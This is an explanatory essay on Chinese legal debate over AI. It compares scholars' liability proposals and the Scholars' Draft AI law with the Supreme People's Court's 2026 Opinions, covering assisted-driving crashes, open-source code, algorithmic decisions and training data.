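Zheng separates AI that assists a person from AI that replaces one. When a doctor reviews and approves an AI's suggestion, the AI affects the patient through the doctor's decision, so a court must ask whether that decision was independent enough to relieve the maker of liability. When the software acts alone, there may be no such decision, although someone may still be at fault for using it in the wrong place or ignoring a warning.

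Because victims can rarely see inside the system, Zheng would also have courts presume, in some circumstances, that the defect caused the harm unless the defendant proved otherwise.

The Opinions instead help victims obtain evidence. If a company refuses without good reason to hand over electronic data it holds, the court may accept the other side's account of what the data would show. In traffic cases, courts can require carmakers, sellers and operators to supply the true and complete driving records needed for the case.

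These methods lead to different results when a company hands over all its records but they are inconclusive. The victim may lose under the Opinions, which give the court no reason to decide against a company that has withheld nothing, but would win under Zheng's presumption. Ji Xuehong, who directs a research centre on the car industry at North China University of Technology, told Liu that carmakers should bear more of the burden of proof because they hold more of the data, a view that supports Zheng's approach.

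### Who pays after a crash?

The Opinions are most detailed on cars. Ranran's *读懂最高法新规* (2026) sets out the steps courts follow, drawing on a commentary by Zhou and colleagues at the court. Courts first apply the ordinary traffic rules to divide responsibility among those involved in the accident. They then ask what caused the accident. If the car was defective, the injured person can claim from its maker or seller.

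In assisted driving, a defect and a careless driver may both contribute to the same damage. The injured person can then sue the driver and the maker or seller in one case. Article 1172 of the Civil Code requires each to pay according to its share of responsibility, or equally if the court cannot determine the shares.

A person who uses a driver-assistance system is still legally the driver. Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) reports a guiding case that applied this rule even to a man who had left the driver's seat. He had been drinking, had fitted a device to defeat the car's monitoring, and slept in the passenger seat while the car drove for 20 minutes. An reports that he received a month and a half in detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan.

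Yet the driver's responsibility does not excuse the maker of a defective car. Liu describes crashes in which the system switched off a second before impact and returned control to a driver who had no time to react. Carmakers can no longer expect such a handover to end the inquiry.

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A driver using assisted driving looks down at a phone. A defect prevents the software from recognising a parked delivery van, and the car hits it, causing 200,000 yuan in damage to the van and its cargo. A court finds the driver 60% responsible and the carmaker 40%.

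For Zheng's tiers, the example assumes that the carmaker counts as the provider and that "one-stop" lets the van's owner collect the whole loss from the carmaker, which can then recover the driver's share. The example leaves out insurance.

| Rule | What the van's owner must prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng, high risk | The loss, and that the driving system contributed to it | The carmaker pays 200,000 however careful it was, and can seek 120,000 from the driver |
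| Zheng, limited risk | The same | The carmaker pays as above, unless it proves that it took due care; the owner must then claim from the driver |
| Zheng, low risk | The same, and that the carmaker failed to take due care | The carmaker pays as above if the owner proves this; otherwise the owner must claim from the driver |
| 2026 Opinions | The loss, the driver's carelessness, a defect in the car, and that the two together caused the loss | The driver pays 120,000 and the carmaker 80,000, or 100,000 each if the court cannot determine the shares |

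The Opinions do not require the owner to prove that the carmaker was careless, because product liability does not depend on fault. In that respect they are better for the owner than Zheng's two lower tiers. But the owner has to prove a defect, which may require an expert and the car's records. Zheng's tiers would exist alongside product liability, so an owner who could prove a defect could also bring a product liability claim.

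The outcomes differ most if the driver has no money. Under the Opinions, the owner receives 80,000 yuan from the carmaker and loses the other 120,000. According to the court's commentary, suing both defendants helps victims when the driver and the insurance cannot cover the loss. The owner does recover more than by suing the driver alone, but Article 1172 does not make the carmaker pay the driver's share. On the reading of "one-stop" used here, Zheng's high-risk tier would make the carmaker pay the remaining 120,000 yuan too.

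If the driver had been alert and blameless, the carmaker would owe the full 200,000 under the Opinions, provided the owner proved the defect. If the owner could not prove it, there might be no one who had to pay. Zheng's high-risk tier would still lead to a payment, which is the clearest practical argument for it.

The Opinions have no similar rule for dividing responsibility when a car is fully automated. Zhang Li, dean of law at China University of Political Science and Law, told An that such a car has no driver whose driving could be at fault, though people inside may have some duty to supervise it. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which went to the national legislature in August 2026, also treats the two kinds of car differently. Makers or importers would be responsible for traffic violations committed while automated driving was on, but the law would treat cars with only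 assisted driving as ordinary cars. Zheng's distinction between assisting and replacing a person leads to much the same division.

### Free open-source software

Many AI systems contain open-source software, which anyone may copy and adapt under a licence. Zheng sees no need for a separate open-source defence in product liability. This appears to conflict directly with the court's Opinions, which give open-source developers and providers special relief.

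An's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026) describes two rules. Under the general rule, courts should consider the type of licence, its restrictions, the safety measures taken and how much the developer disclosed, and reduce or remove liability where appropriate. The more specific rule covers someone who provides some of the code modules needed to develop AI software as free, open-source code and publicly explains their functions and security risks. If another person's use of a module infringes someone's rights, the court *may* find the original developer or provider not liable.

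The court explains in its commentary that these developers earn nothing from the licence and generally cannot control what others do with their code. Zhao Jingwu of Beihang University told Sun Mantao that the article relieves contributors' worries about legal risk. But Fang Jianzhong (2026) of Hangzhou Dianzi University said in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* that the test for fault and the limits of relief for open and closed models still need to become more workable. For example, the article covers "some code modules", and a court could reasonably doubt whether that includes a complete trained model that anyone can download.

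The conflict with Zheng may also be smaller than it looks. The article is among the Opinions' rules on intellectual property, so its effect on claims for physical injury is uncertain. Zheng's application liability already keeps developers from being the first defendant. The Product Quality Law that Zheng wanted revised covered goods made for sale, so it may not cover code given away for free.

Relieving developers of free code from liability does little harm to victims when a company has built the code into something it sells. If a carmaker installs a faulty free module, the injured person can still claim from the carmaker. Victims lose more when an individual runs the module at home and harms a neighbour, since that individual may be the only person left to sue.

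## What rules do these scholars propose for algorithms, data and a general AI law?

Liability rules determine who pays after an AI system causes harm. A general AI law would also set duties that apply beforehand, such as checking a system for bias or explaining its decisions. Zheng Zhifeng wants such a law to state what is already agreed and leave the rest to other statutes. Zheng also wrote the Scholars' Draft, an unofficial full text of a general AI law, with six others.

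### What should a general law leave out?

In the 2024 essays by Yang and colleagues, Zheng gives legislators three tasks: stating (表白), leaving blank (留白) and filling in (补白). Zheng says the AI law should state what China has already learned. It would turn agreed ethical principles into legal ones, adopt useful rules from local experiments, and settle questions that trouble the industry, such as who is liable and what compliance involves.

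Zheng would leave gaps in an AI law because no code has ever contained every rule its society needed. Even the Civil Code, which deals with much older subjects, leaves a good deal open. Zheng's other reasons are that an AI law would combine public and private law, and that scholars do not yet agree on its basic categories.

Zheng gives property rights in data as an example of a question the AI law should leave open. If a hospital's scans help train a diagnostic model, the patients, the hospital and the developer may all claim a share of the value. The AI law would leave room for a later data law to decide between them.

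Later statutes would fill the gaps. Some would cover the components of AI, such as algorithms, computing power and data. Zheng cites the EU's AI Act as a precedent, since it sets standards for training data but leaves the protection of personal data to an older regulation. Other statutes would cover particular uses, because self-driving cars mainly raise questions about accidents, while generative AI raises questions about copyright. Germany, Britain and South Korea have separate laws on self-driving cars, and Shenzhen has a local regulation. The general law could include a chapter on typical uses, with a clause giving other laws precedence where they differ.

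Others who co-wrote the Scholars' Draft also favour a law of broad principles. Cheng Ying, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, would leave road-test permits and liability for medical AI to laws for those industries. Zhang Linghan (2024), in the abstract of *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?*, recommends a statute modelled on the "general provisions" that open a code.

The risk is that a gap lasts for years while people need answers. Courts must then decide cases under older statutes, as they now do under the 2026 Opinions. When it announced the Opinions, the Supreme People's Court also used the common term *leaving blank* for questions on which it saw no consensus.

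Han Xuzhi, another author of the Draft, follows Chen Liang's 2023 article in opposing an AI law divided by ingredient, such as data or algorithms. Han says this division would defeat the law's purpose and blur its boundary with internet law. When software ranks job applicants unfairly, for example, the cause may be the data and the algorithm together. Han would therefore regulate the product or service instead. This objection does not defeat Zheng's plan, because Zheng wants both a general law and laws on the ingredients.

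### Should the law cover research?

Hou Dongde's 2023 article, as Han quotes it, proposes applying the law to AI "research and development", including scientific research, technical development and making products. Han would cover development only when the resulting product or service is meant for other people. Under Han's proposal, the law would apply to a university team when it develops a diagnostic tool for hospitals, but not when it trains a model to study how neural networks learn.

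This test suits universities better than large companies. A company could train a very capable model and keep it for its own researchers, and the law might never apply, even though a theft or an internal failure could harm outsiders. Hou's broader scope would cover that company. Han's exception also fits poorly with Han's criticism of the EU for regulating only AI that companies put on the market or into service. Han wants the law to cover AI from developer to user, but the research exception brings back much the same market test. A threshold based on a model's capability would exempt most university laboratories but not the largest training projects.

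*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the English translation of the Scholars' Draft, excludes scientific research from its scope entirely. Article 95 also excludes personal and family use and free open-source AI, and leaves military AI to the Central Military Commission.

### What is in the Scholars' Draft?

The Draft has 96 articles. Besides Zheng, Han, Cheng and Zhang Linghan, its authors are Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, Zhao Jingwu of Beihang University and Xu Xiaoben of Zhongnan University of Economics and Law. The translation credits them jointly and does not show who wrote which article.

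Some of the Draft's authors hold views that differ from it. Yang argued in a 2024 essay that the law should prevent the use of AI to detect people's emotions at work or in education, but the Draft contains no such ban. Zheng would impose no-fault liability on high-risk AI, whereas Article 85 of the Draft only presumes fault, and only for the most strictly regulated systems.

The Draft divides duties among the three roles:

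- Developers must improve the accuracy and diversity of their training data. They share with providers a duty to assess each product before release for bias, security risks and effects on the public, and to keep the report for at least three years.
- Providers must explain what a product does and where it may fail. They must put hidden markers in its output, add visible labels where the public might be misled, and act against users who break the law.
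- Users have fewer duties. Someone who claims copyright in AI-generated content, for example, must disclose whether AI mainly generated it.

For serious violations, regulators could fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

Stricter rules apply to *critical AI*. This category includes AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (general models that others build on) above a certain level of computing power, size and use. Developers and providers of critical AI must set up a security department, name a person responsible, assess risks every year and prepare for emergencies. Regulators may carry out random inspections.

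The Draft gives no figures for the foundation-model threshold. In an essay, Zhang Linghan defends letting regulators adjust the categories as the technology changes. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, writing about the rival Model AI Law, objects that unclear grades raise companies' costs and make it hard for them to plan. The Model Law instead requires a licence to develop or provide any AI on a list. Providers of other AI need no licence but must register once they have enough users. The Model Law also creates a single AI regulator, while the Draft divides the work among existing departments.

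A list is easier for companies to follow, but a dangerous new system can operate without a license until someone adds it to the list. The number of users is also a poor measure of danger, since a tool for designing toxins could do great harm with very few users. The Draft's broader categories cover such systems better, but a foundation model may be powerful enough to count as critical and still be exempt from every duty because its developer releases it for free as open source.

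Yang Xingfang (2025) reports in *智能向善的新解法* that version 3.0 of the Model Law, released in March 2025, added ethical controls throughout a system's life and a procedure for reviewing policies.

### Special uses

A chapter of the Draft sets rules for nine uses of AI: government, courts, news, medicine, social-media bots, biometric recognition, self-driving cars, social credit and general-purpose AI. Officials, judges and doctors may treat an AI's decision only as a reference. This may be too strict for medicine. Zheng's work on product liability distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that replaces one, but Article 72 seems not to allow for the second kind, such as an insulin pump that sets its own doses.

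Organisations must prefer other methods to biometric recognition when those methods would serve the same purpose. Makers of self-driving cars must not program them to discriminate unreasonably between other road users in an emergency, for instance by steering towards the cheaper of two vehicles. Developers of general-purpose AI must use *value alignment* (techniques that make a model act in line with human values) and report the results of regular safety assessments, though the article sets no standard for passing them.

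### Decisions made by algorithms

If a bank's software rejects a loan application and the decision significantly affects the applicant's interests, Article 35 of the Draft would let the applicant ask the provider for an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone, and have it made again with human participation. The Personal Information Protection Law already gives individuals the first two rights against whoever handles their data. The Draft adds the right to a new decision and extends all three rights to organisations, so a small company could use them. Article 37 would similarly bar employers from punishing or dismissing anyone on the basis of AI alone.

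Article 32 requires developers and providers to take reasonable measures against discrimination by gender, faith, region, age, ethnicity or economic capacity. The last is difficult for lenders, who have good reason to consider income. Read sensibly, the article allows a bank to refuse a loan the applicant cannot repay, but not to treat everyone from a poor district as a bad risk.

Mei Xiaying (2025) of the University of International Business and Economics doubts that rights to an explanation have a sound basis. In the abstract of *人工智能立法的基本问题*, Mei argues that transparency, accountability and explainability will not form a coherent theory until researchers can open the "black box" of deep learning. If nobody knows why a network gave a score, a bank's explanation of that score may be plausible but wrong.

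That is a serious objection to a duty to explain how the model works internally, but a weaker one to more modest duties. The bank can still disclose which information it used and test whether a higher income would have changed the result, and an employee can review the application without understanding the network. The right to a new decision is therefore the most useful part of Article 35, provided the employee has the time and authority to disagree with the software's result.

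The 2026 Opinions are less specific. Article 2 directs courts to help prevent algorithmic discrimination and to protect people's rights to know and choose when a system makes decisions automatically. This is a principle for applying existing statutes and does not create a right to a fresh decision.

### Training data

Article 24 of the Draft would let developers train AI on copyrighted works without permission or payment if the use differs from the work's original purpose, does not interfere with the work's normal use and does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Developers would have to identify the source prominently.

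Cheng's essay gives the commercial reason for such a rule, which is that Chinese developers mostly train on foreign open datasets because copyright makes it hard to assemble good domestic ones from commercial and academic sources. But the conditions in Article 24 would cause disputes. A translation model trained on old novels probably would not replace them, but a chatbot that summarises this morning's newspaper might take the paper's readers. Naming sources would also be difficult for a model trained on millions of documents, unless a published list is enough.

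Under Article 6 of the Opinions, developers generally do not infringe a person's rights by training on personal information that the person made public, or that is otherwise lawfully public, as long as they stay within a *reasonable scope* and the person has not clearly refused. If the use would significantly affect the person's rights, the developer must obtain consent where the law requires it.

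The Personal Information Protection Law already used the phrase "reasonable scope", which, as People's Court Daily reports, judges had found hard to apply. Article 6 lists what they should consider:

- whether using the information is necessary and appropriate for what the model does;
- what type of information it is, how sensitive it is and how its use might affect the person;
- where the person disclosed it, and what uses they could reasonably have expected.

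A professor's public staff page is a fairly easy case because the professor expects strangers to read and reuse it. A patient's post in an online support group is much harder, even if anyone can open the page, because the patient was writing to other patients and health information is sensitive.

One member of the court's judicial committee wanted the Opinions to make companies and judges more careful with personal information. Yet Article 6 leaves much of the responsibility for protecting that information to individuals, who can refuse only after learning that a developer is using their information. A refusal may also come too late to remove what a model has already learned.

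The Draft has no matching exception for public personal information. Article 34 bans the collection of non-essential personal information and lets people ask developers and providers to correct or delete what they hold. If a developer copies a patient's essay about an illness, the copyright exception in Article 24 might cover the copying, but the developer would still need a lawful basis for using the health information.

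### Is it too soon for a single AI law?

Mei thinks the time for a unified AI law has not fully come, because legislators are still changing how they think about the subject, law responds to technology late and within limits, and a unified statute in a new field should be both original and systematic. Mei would build such a law around deep-learning algorithms and the relationship between people and machines, in which people keep control.

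Leaving gaps in the law, as Zheng proposes, would ease the worry about speed, since legislators would not have to settle everything at once. But it would make the demand for originality harder to meet, because a law that only collects agreed rules may add little. The best reply comes from Zhou Hui, who notes that China's existing rules on algorithms and generative AI rank below statutes, which limits what they can cover and what regulators can do under them. A statute could therefore give even familiar rules more force.

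Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue argued in 2024 that the risks of generative AI had become stable enough to classify, so lawmakers could concentrate on a systematic statute. That judgement was premature, because AI agents now act for their users as well as produce text and images, and rules written mainly for generated content do not cover all the risks.

Wang Yi (2026) makes a different case for a dedicated law in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*. Wang argues that scattered rules leave some risks unregulated and regulate others twice, and that a law built around trust could reconcile efficiency, safety and innovation. Trust is a reasonable aim, but lawmakers would still have to choose between these goals when they conflict. For example, a longer safety test may increase public trust but delay a useful medical product.

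The essay in *Twenty-First Century* cautions against basing a law on a list of risks, because AI systems differ in their abilities, uses and stage of development. This is an argument against regulating all AI strictly from the start, but a weaker one against the Draft, which applies its heaviest duties only to critical AI.

China still has no general AI law and has so far legislated on AI mostly in pieces. The State Council's 2023 plan listed an AI bill, but the five-year plan issued that September by the national legislature's Standing Committee did not. Legislators instead revised the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. China Daily reports that the revision supports basic AI research, improves rules on AI ethics and strengthens risk monitoring. Regulators have also written separate rules for chatbots that simulate a person and offer sustained emotional interaction, which exclude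 ordinary customer-service bots. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the Draft as proposed but not enacted.
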